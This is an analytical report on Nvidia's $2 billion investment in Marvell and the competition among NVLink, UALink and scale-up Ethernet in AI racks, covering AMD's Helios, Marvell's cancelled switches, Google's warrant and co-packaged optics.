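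AMD's Helios is the most important system to come out of this effort. It has 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs in 18 nodes of four, the same arrangement as Nvidia's racks. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, announced full-scale production in July 2026, according to ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026). Singal's *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (2026) reported that month that Microsoft was an early user. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was due to be among the first large manufacturers to ship the racks worldwide.

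*AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, June 2026) reports that the first Helios racks use UALink-over-Ethernet instead of native UALink switches. The accelerators still make UALink memory requests but send them inside Ethernet frames, which an Ethernet switch can forward. HPE's version uses a switch from its Juniper Networking business, designed with Broadcom, according to *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (EconoTimes, 2026). UALink had therefore only partly reached production.

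Shilov warned that Ethernet could hold back the rack's performance. An ordinary Ethernet frame adds 38 bytes of addresses, error checks and spacing to whatever it carries, so if a chip sends one 64-byte memory request in each frame, only 63% of the link's bandwidth carries useful data. Packing 16 requests into a frame raises the share to 96%, but the first request may have to wait for the others. The new scale-up versions of Ethernet are meant to shorten the headers, but engineers still have to accept some delay to use the link efficiently.

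When HPE announced its Helios plans in December 2025, it advertised 260 terabytes per second of bandwidth for a rack, the same figure that Nvidia gives for 72 accelerators on sixth-generation NVLink. A buyer would need to see both racks run the same model to know how much Helios's extra delay reduces performance.

3DTested had warned that AMD might have to turn to Ethernet if UALink switches were not ready in 2026. ABI Research attributes AMD's move to a lack of good enough SerDes, the circuits that turn a chip's data into a fast stream of bits for a wire. It rates Nvidia's among the best, with only Broadcom's comparable and Marvell's still catching up. AMD and HPE therefore chose Broadcom's circuits and, with them, Ethernet. The two explanations are compatible, since a switch needs hundreds of these circuits and a lack of good ones could delay it. By October 2026 Marvell had at least announced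 a retimer, a chip that restores weakened signals, with 16 lanes of the required speed and support for both UALink and Ethernet, according to ServerNews' *Marvell представила ретаймер и DSP-чип нового поколения для ИИ-кластеров* (2026).

Two smaller companies might still fill the gap in switches. The Next Platform's *Upscale AI Nabs Cash To Forge “SkyHammer” Scale Up Fabric Switch* reports that Upscale AI had raised $300 million by January 2026 to develop SkyHammer, a switch chip for UALink and for an Ethernet-based rival. Converge Digest's *Astera Labs Ships 320-Lane Scorpio Fabric Switch for AI Scale-Up Clusters* reports that Astera Labs was already shipping a 320-lane scale-up switch to hyperscalers. The switch lets accelerators use each other's memory directly and does some arithmetic in the network. Other links can work in the same way, so these features do not make it a UALink switch,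 but it gives hyperscalers another product to buy.

### Ethernet inside the rack

Broadcom has been the strongest supporter of Ethernet for scale-up networks. Press accounts of the Marvell deal list it among UALink's backers, which is misleading about its commercial interests. Broadcom opposed Nvidia's control of the rack, but it also had its own alternative to NVLink to sell. In 2025 it published a specification, Scale-Up Ethernet, and sought to make it a standard through the Open Compute Project, APNIC reports. That July it began shipping Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet switch chip designed for scale-up networks.

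Other companies then moved in the same direction. In October 2025 Meta put forward Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) at the Open Compute Project's summit. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium had been improving Ethernet mainly for the larger networks between racks, though some of its changes also help within racks. The first release candidate of its specification ran to 565 pages, according to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, which contrasts it with the much simpler UALink specification. A simpler switch should be easier to design and should forward data faster, but this was of little use to engineers while UALink switches did not exist.

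Futurum Group compares NVLink's position with an earlier contest between Ethernet and InfiniBand, a specialised network Nvidia sells for connecting machines. InfiniBand was faster, but Ethernet won most of the market because it was cheaper and more companies sold it. SemiAnalysis gives this account some support, reporting that Nvidia's own Spectrum-X Ethernet products were far outselling its InfiniBand line.

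The comparison is only partly encouraging for Nvidia's rivals. When buyers moved to Ethernet, Nvidia lost little because it sold them the equipment. SemiAnalysis also found that standard Ethernet still performed far worse unless a supplier put a lot of work into its own version. Delay matters even more within a rack, where accelerators may exchange results after every layer of a model. Ethernet's success between racks makes success inside them plausible, but Helios will be a much better test.

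| | NVLink | Native UALink | Scale-up Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in one network | 72 today; Nvidia plans up to 1,152 | Up to 1,024 in the specification | 72 in Helios |
| Who sets the rules | Nvidia | A consortium with about 100 members | Broadcom and several industry groups |
| Who can design for it | Partners that Nvidia selects | Anyone can download the specification | Any company that makes Ethernet chips |
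| Switch suppliers | Nvidia | Upscale AI planned one; Marvell cancelled its own | Broadcom; Marvell planned samples in mid-2026 |
| Production racks by early December 2026 | Yes | No clear example | Yes, AMD's Helios |

### Google's and Amazon's own links

The largest designers of custom chips did not wait for these standards. Google connects its TPUs through its own Inter-Chip Interconnect. Each TPU has direct links to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and optical switches join blocks of the grid into larger systems. Google said that its Ironwood TPU, announced in April 2025, could work in groups of up to 9,216 chips, far more than NVLink can join today. However, data for a distant chip must pass through other chips, while any two accelerators in an NVLink rack are one switch apart. The design suits Google because its engineers also write the software that divides models across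 the grid.

Amazon's NeuronSwitch, already used with Trainium3, works more like NVLink. Google and Amazon each spent years developing their chips, links and software together. Neither has announced licences that would let other chip designers use its link, so these networks improve their own bargaining positions but don't help start-ups.

Tom's Hardware suggested in March 2026 that Broadcom's customers might eventually face pressure to put their chips in NVLink racks. There was little sign of this by December, and AMD, UALink's best-known supporter, had moved towards Broadcom's kind of network.

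### Marvell's cancelled switches

Marvell entered the UALink market in June 2025, a month after it became an NVLink Fusion partner. It first offered parts for custom chips, which let customers order an accelerator with a built-in UALink controller, a matching custom switch, or both, according to Marvell. By late 2025 it also planned standard switches. Zacks' *MRVL's Data Center Switching Business Expands* lists two scale-up models, with capacities of 115 and 57 terabits per second. Converge Digest quotes Marvell's Koopmans as expecting the larger one, a UALink switch, in the second half of 2026.

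Marvell's switch chip would have had four times the bandwidth of a fifth-generation NVLink switch chip, which carries 28.8 terabits per second when counted in one direction, as switch makers usually do. Nine of Marvell's switches could have connected 72 accelerators at the speed of sixth-generation NVLink. Each accelerator would have used 72 lanes, eight to every switch, and any two accelerators could have communicated through a single switch. Given how neatly these numbers fit, Marvell probably designed the chip for racks of this size.

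For several months after Nvidia's investment, Marvell kept presenting itself as a supplier for both NVLink and its alternatives. Marvell's *Scalable Switching Platforms for AI and Cloud Workloads* lists ESUN, Ultra Ethernet, UALink and NVLink Fusion as networks its designs support. In June the company announced the Teralynx T100, an Ethernet switch for use inside and between racks, with first samples due that quarter, according to a report on longform.social.

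Marvell then cancelled its native UALink switches. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that the company would concentrate on UALink-over-Ethernet, ESUN and other Ethernet-based products. Murphy explained the decision on an earnings call with a networking-industry saying, "Ethernet always wins." Marvell had promised samples for the half-year ending in January 2027, so it cancelled the switches around the time customers were due to receive samples.

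Customers lose little bandwidth from the cancellation. The T100 has up to 512 ports. If each runs at 200 gigabits per second, the chip carries 102.4 terabits per second, about 11% less than the cancelled switch. Their main loss is a network designed only for memory requests, with less delay and less wasted space in each transmission.

The decision also changes the value of XConn to Marvell, which told shareholders that it was buying the company partly to strengthen its UALink team. That reason had largely disappeared within ten months. XConn's engineers can presumably work on Ethernet scale-up switches instead, and its existing PCIe and CXL products do not depend on UALink.

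### Nvidia's stakes in UALink's backers

By the time Marvell cancelled its switches, Nvidia owned shares in at least two companies that had backed UALink, Marvell and Intel. It had bought $5 billion of Intel stock, and Intel had agreed to connect its Xeon processors to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink. An obvious suspicion is that Nvidia was paying members of the UALink consortium to neglect the competing standard. To hold UALink back, Nvidia would only need the few companies able to make a large switch to work on other products, even if the consortium kept publishing specifications.

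The timing fits this suspicion. Eight months after Nvidia invested, Marvell dropped the product that competed most directly with NVLink's switches. The purchase agreement is still secret, so nobody outside the companies can rule out a promise about competing products. Even without such a promise, Marvell's managers might have hesitated to put their best engineers on a switch that threatened an important new partner.

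The evidence better supports an ordinary commercial explanation. AMD should have been the first large customer for UALink switches, but HPE announced an Ethernet design for AMD's rack in December 2025, almost four months before Nvidia invested in Marvell. That gave switch makers good reason to doubt that they would sell enough native UALink chips to recover their cost. Shilov reports that other adopters were also abandoning UALink.

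Marvell also has a strong interest in keeping customers away from NVLink's switches, which only Nvidia makes. In an Ethernet rack, Marvell can sell the switches as well as the custom accelerators. It expected more than $600 million of revenue from data-centre switches in fiscal 2027, about twice the previous year's, according to Tom's Hardware. The products it chose over native UALink also compete with NVLink, so Nvidia's $2 billion investment had not kept Marvell out of scale-up switching, if that was Nvidia's aim.

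Nvidia's investments may have slowed UALink a little by giving Marvell and Intel another way to sell into AI racks. But UALink's main problem, which existed before the Marvell deal, was that it had no switch when AMD needed one. IEEE ComSoc calls Marvell one of the few major chip companies in both camps. That position is most valuable if customers still have a real choice, so Marvell has a reason to support at least one competitor to NVLink.

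### What this means for lock-in

The failure of native UALink switches alone does not prove the critics right about lock-in. If Helios performs close to Nvidia's racks on the same models, custom chip designers will have a credible alternative from several suppliers, which would limit what Nvidia can charge. Customers that have already built their chips around NVLink could change networks with their next accelerator.

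If Ethernet works but remains slower, Nvidia can charge for the difference. Nvidia estimates that each doubling of bandwidth adds 30% to 40% to performance, so a rack with half the useful bandwidth would do 71% to 77% as much work. For a $7.8 million rack, the faster network would be worth about $1.8 million to $2.2 million to the buyer. That is more than the $1.3 million that Morgan Stanley's estimates leave for all the switches and network parts in a Vera Rubin rack, so Nvidia would have room to raise prices. But the premium would come from a better product, and customers with less demanding models could refuse to pay it.

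The critics' case would be strongest if Ethernet failed inside the rack and nobody revived the native UALink switch. Even then, some buyers would be more locked in than others. Amazon could fall back on NeuronSwitch if Nvidia raised its prices after Trainium4, and Google does not need NVLink. A start-up such as d-Matrix has no scale-up switch of comparable size, so it would have to accept Nvidia's terms or sell its accelerators in smaller systems.

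## Whether the deal ties Marvell to Nvidia

By December 2026, the evidence suggested that Marvell would keep working as freely as before for its many customers who want to replace Nvidia's chips, despite Nvidia's $2 billion investment. Those customers had reason to doubt this, but four months after the investment, Marvell signed a much larger agreement to develop custom chips for Google, including accelerators for inference. Nvidia's shares give it little power over Marvell, though it can still apply pressure, mainly as a customer and a supplier of technology.

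### Nvidia's means of influence

Nvidia holds about 2.4% of Marvell, has no board seat and cannot vote for directors. It can vote on other matters, probably including whether to issue new shares for the Lumentum merger, but other shareholders have more than 97% of the votes.

Nvidia's lack of a board seat also protects customers' secrets. A hyperscaler that commissions a chip must share its plans with the design house years before the product appears. Marvell's directors may learn about such projects, but the published terms give Nvidia no right to that information.

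Nvidia probably has the most influence over Marvell through its orders. On the May earnings call, Murphy said Marvell had long been a key supplier of optical DSPs and of the small analogue chips that send and receive signals in optical links, according to Benzinga. These products belong to Marvell's largest data-centre business, so losing Nvidia's orders would hurt Marvell, though it does not publish Nvidia's share of its sales. Moving the orders elsewhere would also be risky for Nvidia, since Murphy in August described industry-wide shortages.

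Nvidia could also delay Marvell's access to new versions of NVLink. A delay would be serious for a customer that had designed its accelerator around Nvidia's chiplet, but it would not affect Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium3, which use Google's and Amazon's own links.

The prospect of more money from Nvidia should matter less. Marvell's operations generated $2.02 billion in cash in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, slightly more than Nvidia invested, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026). Marvell held $3.9 billion in cash at the end of October.

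Informal pressure might leave no public trace. The best available test is whether Marvell kept accepting work that Nvidia had reason to dislike.

### The Google agreement

On 14 April, two weeks after Nvidia's investment, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Google's TPU Talks Just Made Marvell Technology a Must-Buy AI Stock* (2026) relayed a claim by the research firm FundaAI that Google was negotiating TPU projects with Marvell. Marvell would provide design services, much as MediaTek already did, and the talks reportedly also covered a chip for running large language models.

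Marvell and Google signed their agreement on 29 July. Its inference accelerators are the most awkward part for Nvidia, because they can do work that Google or its cloud customers might otherwise run on GPUs. The other products, such as storage and memory controllers, do not replace GPUs, but they can make Google's TPU systems more competitive.

On 18 August Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Google earns 1,360,867 of them simply by waiting, in equal quarterly instalments over the first year. It earns the other 57,610,040 in 240 equal tranches, one for each $500 million of custom products that it and its affiliates buy. The calculation is:

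240 × $500 million = $120 billion of purchases for the whole warrant

57,610,040 ÷ 240 = about 240,042 shares for each tranche

Purchases count from the third quarter of fiscal 2027 to the end of fiscal 2033, or six and a half years. To earn every share, Google would have to buy an average of about $18.5 billion a year, more than twice Marvell's total revenue in fiscal 2026.

The $120 billion is a maximum, and Google has not promised to spend it. In its filing, Marvell describes the purchases as "discretionary". On the August call, Murphy agreed with analysts' arithmetic for the total but said it assumed every programme reached its maximum, according to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026). Google can also give work to Broadcom and MediaTek, and Futurum lists a reported Google inference chip, Frozen v2, among the competition.

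Murphy said the warrant covered programmes that Google had awarded to Marvell over several years, as well as new designs and possible future ones. Marvell might have kept the older work whatever Nvidia thought of it, so not all of the $120 billion in revenue is evidence of Marvell's independence.

Marvell expanded its work for Google after Nvidia became a shareholder, and gave Google a financial reason to buy more. If the unpublished purchase agreement contains a promise about competing products, it was not broad enough to prevent this. Marvell did cancel its UALink switches in December, after Murphy had told investors in late August that their development was "coming along nicely". Weak demand explains the cancellation better than pressure from Nvidia does.

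Marvell also has an unusually strong reason to keep Google as a customer, since few suppliers would give up a contract of this size to please a shareholder with 2.4% of the stock. A small order from a start-up whose chip competes directly with Nvidia's GPUs would be a harder test of Marvell's independence, but no such case has become public.

### How the warrants differ from Nvidia's purchase

The Google warrant works much like a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. At the October price of about $251.56, Google could profit by $44.98 on each share it had earned. One tranche would be worth about $10.8 million, or 2.2% of the $500 million Google spent to earn it. If the share price reached $413.16, twice the exercise price, the discount would be about 10%. Below the exercise price of $206.58, Google would have no reason to exercise the warrant.

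At the October share price, Google would profit by about $2.7 billion if it exercised the warrant in full, which it could do only after buying $120 billion of chips. Press accounts made the warrant sound more valuable. ICTbusiness' *Marvell Gives Google Right to Buy $12 Billion Stake* put its worth at about $12.18 billion, which is the amount Google would have to pay Marvell for the shares.

Amazon has a smaller warrant of the same type. Marvell issued it on 2 December 2025, the day it announced the purchase of Celestial AI and almost four months before Nvidia invested. Amazon can earn the right to buy up to 1,045,171 shares at $87.0029 each by buying Celestial's optical products, which Marvell calls "photonic fabric". Marvell counts direct and indirect purchases but did not publish the amount Amazon must spend to earn each share. Amazon may pay for the shares in cash or accept fewer shares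 instead. At the October price, the full warrant would be worth about $172 million to Amazon.

| | Amazon | Nvidia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Maximum number of shares | 1,045,171 | 21,778,000 | 58,970,907 |
| Price per share | $87.00 | $91.84 | $206.58 |
| Paid for the shares at the start | Nothing disclosed | $2 billion | Nothing disclosed |
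| How the investor earns them | By buying photonic products | No further condition | Mostly by buying custom chips |
| Period in which purchases count | To the end of 2030 | None | To the end of fiscal 2033 |
| Deadline for exercise | Before 2 December 2031 | None published | 18 August 2033 |

Nvidia has already paid for its Marvell shares, so it can lose money if the share price falls, and it profits from a rise even if it never buys another Marvell product. Amazon and Google don't take that risk because they hold warrants, which they can let expire, but they earn most or all of their shares only by giving Marvell business.

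The warrants therefore encourage customers to stay with Marvell. In December 2024, Amazon had already signed a five-year agreement covering several generations of products, according to Marvell (2024). *Marvell at Cantor Fitzgerald* (2025) said the relationship included incentives tied to revenue milestones. Nvidia's shares in Marvell give it no comparable incentive to order from the company, although it may have other reasons to.

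Google would become a larger Marvell shareholder than Nvidia if it bought $43 billion of chips and exercised the part of the warrant it had earned by then. If it earned and exercised the whole warrant, it would own about 6% of Marvell, and Nvidia's share would fall to about 2.3%. ICTbusiness reports that this would make Google Marvell's fifth-largest investor. Google could also vote for directors.

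Nvidia profits a little when Marvell wins business from Google. Marvell's shares rose 9.8% on news of their chip design deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026). If the earlier share price was close to the warrant's exercise price, that rise added about $440 million to the value of Nvidia's stake.

But the stake is too small to make Nvidia indifferent to lost sales. Suppose Google spends $500 million on Marvell's inference accelerators instead of Nvidia's GPUs. At the 37.5% adjusted operating margin Marvell reported for its third quarter, it might earn about $188 million before interest and tax. Nvidia would lose $500 million in revenue, while its 2.4% share of Marvell's profit would be about $4.5 million, and probably less, because custom chips bring Marvell lower margins than its other products. Nvidia therefore still has a commercial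 reason to prefer that Marvell's custom accelerators not replace its GPUs, even if it accepts that its partners will design some.

### Where Marvell's growth comes from

Marvell's reliance on Nvidia also depends on how much of its growth requires Nvidia's help. Its year-on-year revenue growth accelerated through 2026, from 28% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 to 37% in the second and 52% in the third, when revenue reached $3.155 billion. Data centres provided $2.65 billion of the third-quarter total, or 84%, while revenue from communications and other markets fell 9%, 金融界 reported. Data centres therefore accounted for all of that quarter's growth. For the fourth quarter, Marvell forecast revenue of about $3.9 billion and expected its data-centre business to more than double from a year earlier, according to TechPowerUp.

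Marvell raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 four times in nine months. The October figures come from an investor presentation on 6 October, which 金融界's *Marvell上调2028财年营收预期至约200亿美元，预计2031财年营收700亿至900亿美元* (2026) summarises.

| Forecast made in 2026 | Revenue in fiscal 2028 | What Marvell emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the deal | About $15 billion | Custom revenue at least doubling |
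| May | About $16.5 billion | Optical and other links, and a stronger forecast for custom chips |
| August | About $18 billion | Optical links inside racks, switches and custom chips |
| October | About $20 billion | Demand for data-centre chips, with custom chips becoming a major source of growth |
| December | Reportedly more than $22 billion | Strong orders for AI products |

The total increase since March is more than $7 billion, or nearly half the original forecast. Murphy gave the fullest explanation in August, when he said links and switches were probably the largest part of that month's $1.5 billion increase, with a smaller contribution from custom chips. Marvell's earlier targets already included the revenue it expected from the Google agreement through fiscal 2028, so the agreement did not cause the increase.

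Marvell's gross margin forecasts also suggest that growth came from more than custom chips. In August, its finance chief expected the adjusted gross margin to stay between 57.5% and 58.5% in the fourth quarter, partly because low-margin custom chips were growing quickly. By December, the forecast had risen to between 59% and 60%. Higher-margin products such as optical chips may have sold better than expected, though lower costs could have had the same effect.

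Custom chips are still an important part of Marvell's plan. The company expects custom revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, and Murphy said in May that the growth would come in roughly equal parts from existing programmes, chips that sit beside an accelerator, and a new accelerator for another large customer. He also said Marvell had custom work at all the American hyperscalers. The accelerator customers are generally trying to depend less on Nvidia's GPUs, and Marvell would be less likely to meet its forecasts if it turned them away.

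### How much Marvell credits to NVLink Fusion

Marvell has not publicly attributed any specific amount of revenue to NVLink Fusion. Murphy came closest in May, when an analyst asked about switches for racks that use Ethernet, UALink or NVLink. He said the $16.5 billion forecast for fiscal 2028 included "very little or nothing" from this market. That answer covered all three types of network, so the amount from NVLink could be no larger.

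In August he again named the expanded partnership with Nvidia as one of Marvell's three routes into scale-up switching, but gave no revenue figure. He also credited switches with part of the increase in the forecast, but did not fully separate those used inside racks from those used between them, so NVLink Fusion could have contributed a little by then. Futurum Group's *Marvell Q2 FY 2027* attributed the faster data-centre growth expected in fiscal 2028 partly to custom chips, but Marvell had other programmes that could explain it.

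Marvell's longer-term target for custom revenue also came before the Nvidia deal. In May, Murphy repeated a goal of more than $10 billion in fiscal 2029. He traced it to a target of about $8 billion that Marvell had set in April 2024 and raised in June 2025. He said the designs needed to meet the goal had largely been in place since the summer of 2025, and that newer orders were "like an insurance policy". In August he told analysts to expect higher custom revenue from fiscal 2029 onwards, citing the Google agreement.

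Marvell could meet its published forecasts with little or no help from the NVLink Fusion programme, which limits what Nvidia could threaten to take away. Nvidia's investment may still have commercial value for Marvell. New NVLink designs would take about two years to bring in revenue, and Nvidia may buy more of Marvell's optical products, which would raise revenue without appearing as NVLink Fusion sales.

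Google may have more influence over Marvell than Nvidia does in the long run. At its investor day, Marvell forecast revenue of $70 billion to $90 billion for fiscal 2031, while Wall Street analysts expected about $47 billion. If Google were then buying at the average rate needed to earn its whole warrant, it would provide 21% to 26% of Marvell's forecast revenue. Marvell would have to weigh any request from Nvidia against the risk of losing a customer of that size, and Google could reduce its orders without breaking any published commitment.

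## Silicon photonics and the plan to replace copper links with light

Several analysts thought Nvidia wanted Marvell mainly for its optical technology, which moves data as light instead of electricity. The Next Platform argued on 31 March 2026 that the deal was about much more than NVLink Fusion. AllMind AI's *The $2 Billion Nvidia Deal With Marvell Is About A Lot More* summarises the argument that Marvell might gain access to the NVLink protocol and combine it with the optical links and switches it had just acquired by buying Celestial AI and XConn.

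*NVIDIA’s US$2B Marvell Deal*, by the research firm TrendForce, makes a broader version of the argument. Nvidia had already bought stakes in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent, and TrendForce thought Marvell would extend Nvidia's optical technology from switches to custom accelerators. Hyperscalers could then design their own processors and still depend on optical links that Nvidia defined.

If TrendForce is right, the investment could pay off even if few customers choose NVLink Fusion, because Nvidia also needs optical links for its own GPUs. Tom's Hardware saw the deal mainly as a way to tie Marvell's custom chips to NVLink and treated optics as secondary.

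### What the companies promised

In their joint release, Marvell and Nvidia said they would "collaborate on silicon photonics technology", which involves making parts on silicon chips that send and receive light. They also mentioned "advanced optical interconnect solutions". They named no product, gave no date and did not explain how they would divide the work.

Some press accounts tied the investment to silicon photonics more closely than the companies did. In the release, the sentence about the $2 billion comes after the one about silicon photonics and begins "In addition". Optics.org's *NVidia invests $ 2 billion in Marvell Technology in silicon photonics partnership* (2026) replaced those words with "With that objective", which presented the photonics work as the purpose of the investment rather than a separate announcement.

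Counterpoint Research expected the partnership to connect Marvell's optics directly to Nvidia's NVLink and Spectrum-X switches. That is a reasonable guess, but the companies did not announce it, so the case for it depends mostly on what each company makes and what the other lacks.

### Why copper runs out

A copper link sends data as rapid changes in voltage, and some of the signal's energy turns into heat on the way. The loss grows with frequency because fast-changing currents crowd into the surface of the wire, which raises its resistance, and because the insulation absorbs more energy.

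Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), and each 10 dB cuts the signal's power to a tenth. If a metre of cable loses 10 dB, a tenth of the power remains after one metre and a hundredth after two. A link that works well at one speed may therefore have to be much shorter at the next higher speed.

The problem already appears inside a single switch. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss between a switch chip and a front-panel module at up to 22 dB for a 200-gigabit-per-second lane, which leaves as little as 0.6% of the signal's power. Extra circuits called retimers can rebuild the signal, but they use power and add delay. According to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet*, Nvidia might have needed two retimers per port just to reach the front panel.

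Optical links have already largely replaced copper between racks. Large AI clusters often have their first level of switches at the end of a row of racks, too far from the servers for copper to carry 800 gigabits per second. As a result, nearly every link from a server to a switch is now optical, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s $4B Optics Bet Signals Photonics as AI’s Next Bottleneck*.

NVLink still runs on copper because its links stay within a rack. The optical-industry site Gazettabyte explains that larger scale-up networks will have to cover tens of metres and carry tens of terabits per second from each processor package, which copper cannot do. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Nvidia has been unable to double the speed of each copper lane again, from 224 to 448 gigabits per second.

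### How an optical link works

Most optical links in data centres use plug-in modules, which slot into the front of a switch or a network card. Data going from one switch to another through such modules pass through these steps:

1. The switch chip sends an electrical signal across its circuit board and through a connector into the module.
2. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module cleans up the signal and restores its timing. The signal has four voltage levels, so each pulse represents two bits. A 200-gigabit lane needs about 100 billion pulses per second.
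3. A driver amplifies the pulses and feeds them to a modulator, which changes the brightness of a laser beam to match.
4. The light travels through a glass fibre, which loses less than half a decibel per kilometre.
5. At the other end, a photodetector turns the light into a tiny electric current, and a transimpedance amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage.
6. A second DSP works out which of the four levels each pulse had, and the module passes the data to the receiving switch.

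Marvell sells the DSPs, drivers and amplifiers for this path. It can therefore earn money from each link without selling the whole module.

Co-packaged optics removes the long electrical path at the start. The modulators and photodetectors sit on a small chip called an optical engine, in the same package as the switch chip, and the fibre plugs in beside it. Nvidia's version cuts the electrical loss from 22 dB to about 4 dB, which leaves about 40% of the signal's power instead of 0.6%. The signal is then strong enough that the optical engine doesn't need a DSP.

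The lasers stay outside the package, where technicians can reach them and the heat of the switch chip affects them less. They shine continuously, and the modulators in the engine encode the data in their light. In slides from August 2025, Nvidia (2025) showed eight lasers for every 1.6 terabits per second in a plug-in module but two in its co-packaged design, because one laser can supply four lanes.

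### The energy cost of a bit

Engineers compare links by the energy they use for each bit, measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A terabit is a trillion bits, so the units cancel:

watts = picojoules per bit × terabits per second

According to Nvidia, its co-packaged port uses 5 watts, compared with 25 watts for a plug-in module. Nvidia specifies on its technical blog that the comparison is for a port of 1.6 terabits per second. Dividing the watts by 1.6 gives 3.1 picojoules per bit for co-packaged optics and 15.6 for the module. The table also includes Nvidia's less favourable figures from August 2025. The last column is for a switch with 64 such ports, the number of plug-in modules that one of Nvidia's photonic Ethernet switches replaces.

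| Type of link | Power per 1.6 Tb/s port | Energy per bit | Power for 64 ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in module, August 2025 figure | 30 W | 18.8 pJ | 1,920 W |
| Co-packaged optics, August 2025 figure | 9 W | 5.6 pJ | 576 W |
| Plug-in module, current figure | 25 W | 15.6 pJ | 1,600 W |
| Co-packaged optics, current figure | 5 W | 3.1 pJ | 320 W |

In the older figures, lasers used 10 of the plug-in module's 30 watts but only 2 of the co-packaged port's 9, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Commercializes Silicon Photonics with InfiniBand and Ethernet Switches* (2025). Lower laser power therefore accounted for 8 of the 21 watts saved. Most of the other 13 probably came from removing the DSP, which Nvidia describes as the key to the improvement.

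Nvidia does not specify whether its newer figure of 5 watts includes the lasers, which could make a large difference. In published notes on the design, Andy Sun estimates that eight lanes need roughly 0.1 watts of light at the modulators. Because some light is lost entering and leaving the chips, the laser must produce three times as much, or 0.3 watts. A laser that turns 15% of its electricity into light would draw 2 watts, and its power supply would raise the total to about 3 watts.

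The same arithmetic shows why engineers have kept copper inside the rack. An accelerator on sixth-generation NVLink sends 1.8 terabytes, or 14.4 terabits, per second in each direction. It would need the equivalent of nine 1.6-terabit ports, with optics at both the accelerator and the switch:

Plug-in modules: 9 × 2 × 25 W × 72 accelerators = 32.4 kW per rack

Co-packaged optics: 9 × 2 × 5 W × 72 accelerators = 6.5 kW per rack

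A plain copper cable uses no power itself, although the circuits at each end do. Replacing it with plug-in optical modules would use much more power. Co-packaged optics would use far less than the modules, but a buyer would still need a reason to accept the increase over copper, such as connecting more accelerators than one rack can hold.

### Nvidia's photonic switches

Nvidia already had its own co-packaged optics when it invested in Marvell. It had announced two lines of photonic switches a year earlier, both for scale-out networks. Quantum-X uses InfiniBand and has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Spectrum-X Photonics uses Ethernet and comes in versions of 102.4 and 409.6 terabits per second.

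The cloud company Lambda put Quantum-X into production alongside GB300 racks in June 2026, according to Glenn Lockwood. In *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda*, Mujtaba puts the power saving at 3 kilowatts per rack. Based on Nvidia's 2025 figures, one 144-port switch would save about 1.5 kilowatts, so the claim is plausible for a rack with two switches. The Ethernet line is now in full production, and Nvidia names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as its first adopters.

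Nvidia built these products without any announced contribution from Marvell. TSMC makes the photonic chips with a process called COUPE, and Coherent and Lumentum are the main laser suppliers, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*. For the Ethernet switches, Nvidia credits TSMC, Lumentum, the packaging company SPIL and the assembler Foxconn. This is strong evidence that Nvidia did not need Marvell to enter silicon photonics.

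### The plan for optical NVLink

Nvidia had less to show on the scale-up network. At its GTC conference in March 2026, two weeks before the Marvell deal, it presented systems that use light to extend NVLink beyond one or two racks. The table follows the roadmap Patel and colleagues drew up after the conference. The number in each system's name is the number of GPUs it connects.

| System | Construction | Links inside each rack | Links between racks |
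|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | One rack | Copper | None |
| NVL144 | One larger rack, called Kyber | Copper | None |
| NVL288 | Two Kyber racks | Copper | Copper |
| NVL576 | Eight racks of 72 | Copper | Co-packaged optics |
| NVL1152 | Eight Kyber racks | Probably copper | Co-packaged optics |

NVL576 belongs to the Rubin Ultra generation, and Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to make only a small number for testing. The Decoder reported that Nvidia had already built a working prototype, called Polyphe, from older GB200 hardware. NVL1152 belongs to the next generation, Feynman, which Nvidia plans to launch in 2028.

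Accounts differ on how far Feynman will replace copper. Huang told financial analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics). Counterpoint Research also describes Feynman as moving from copper to optical NVLink. But Nvidia wrote that the Kyber rack would support scale-up over both copper and co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues expect copper between the GPUs and the switches in each rack, because optics is still too costly, unreliable and hard to manufacture there. They warn that the roadmap could easily change.

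This disagreement affects how useful Marvell could be. If Patel and colleagues are right, the first optical NVLink systems will have their optics on Nvidia's switches. An accelerator designed by Marvell would still connect to its switch through copper, so it would need no optical parts. Marvell's best opportunity would come later, when processors need optics of their own.

Nvidia is also working on that later step. In October 2026 it showed a prototype called Optics-on-Interposer. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as a design for AI servers after 2028. An interposer is a thin slice of silicon that connects the chips in a package. Moving the optical engine onto it shortens the electrical path again, which saves power and fits more bandwidth into the same space.

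### What Marvell brings

Marvell's optical DSPs are its most valuable contribution for now, because it can ship them in volume while the newer technology matures. But when Nvidia replaces a plug-in module with co-packaged optics, the module's DSP is no longer needed. Nvidia's optical plans therefore threaten part of Marvell's largest data-centre business, which gives Marvell a strong reason to want a role in whatever replaces those modules.

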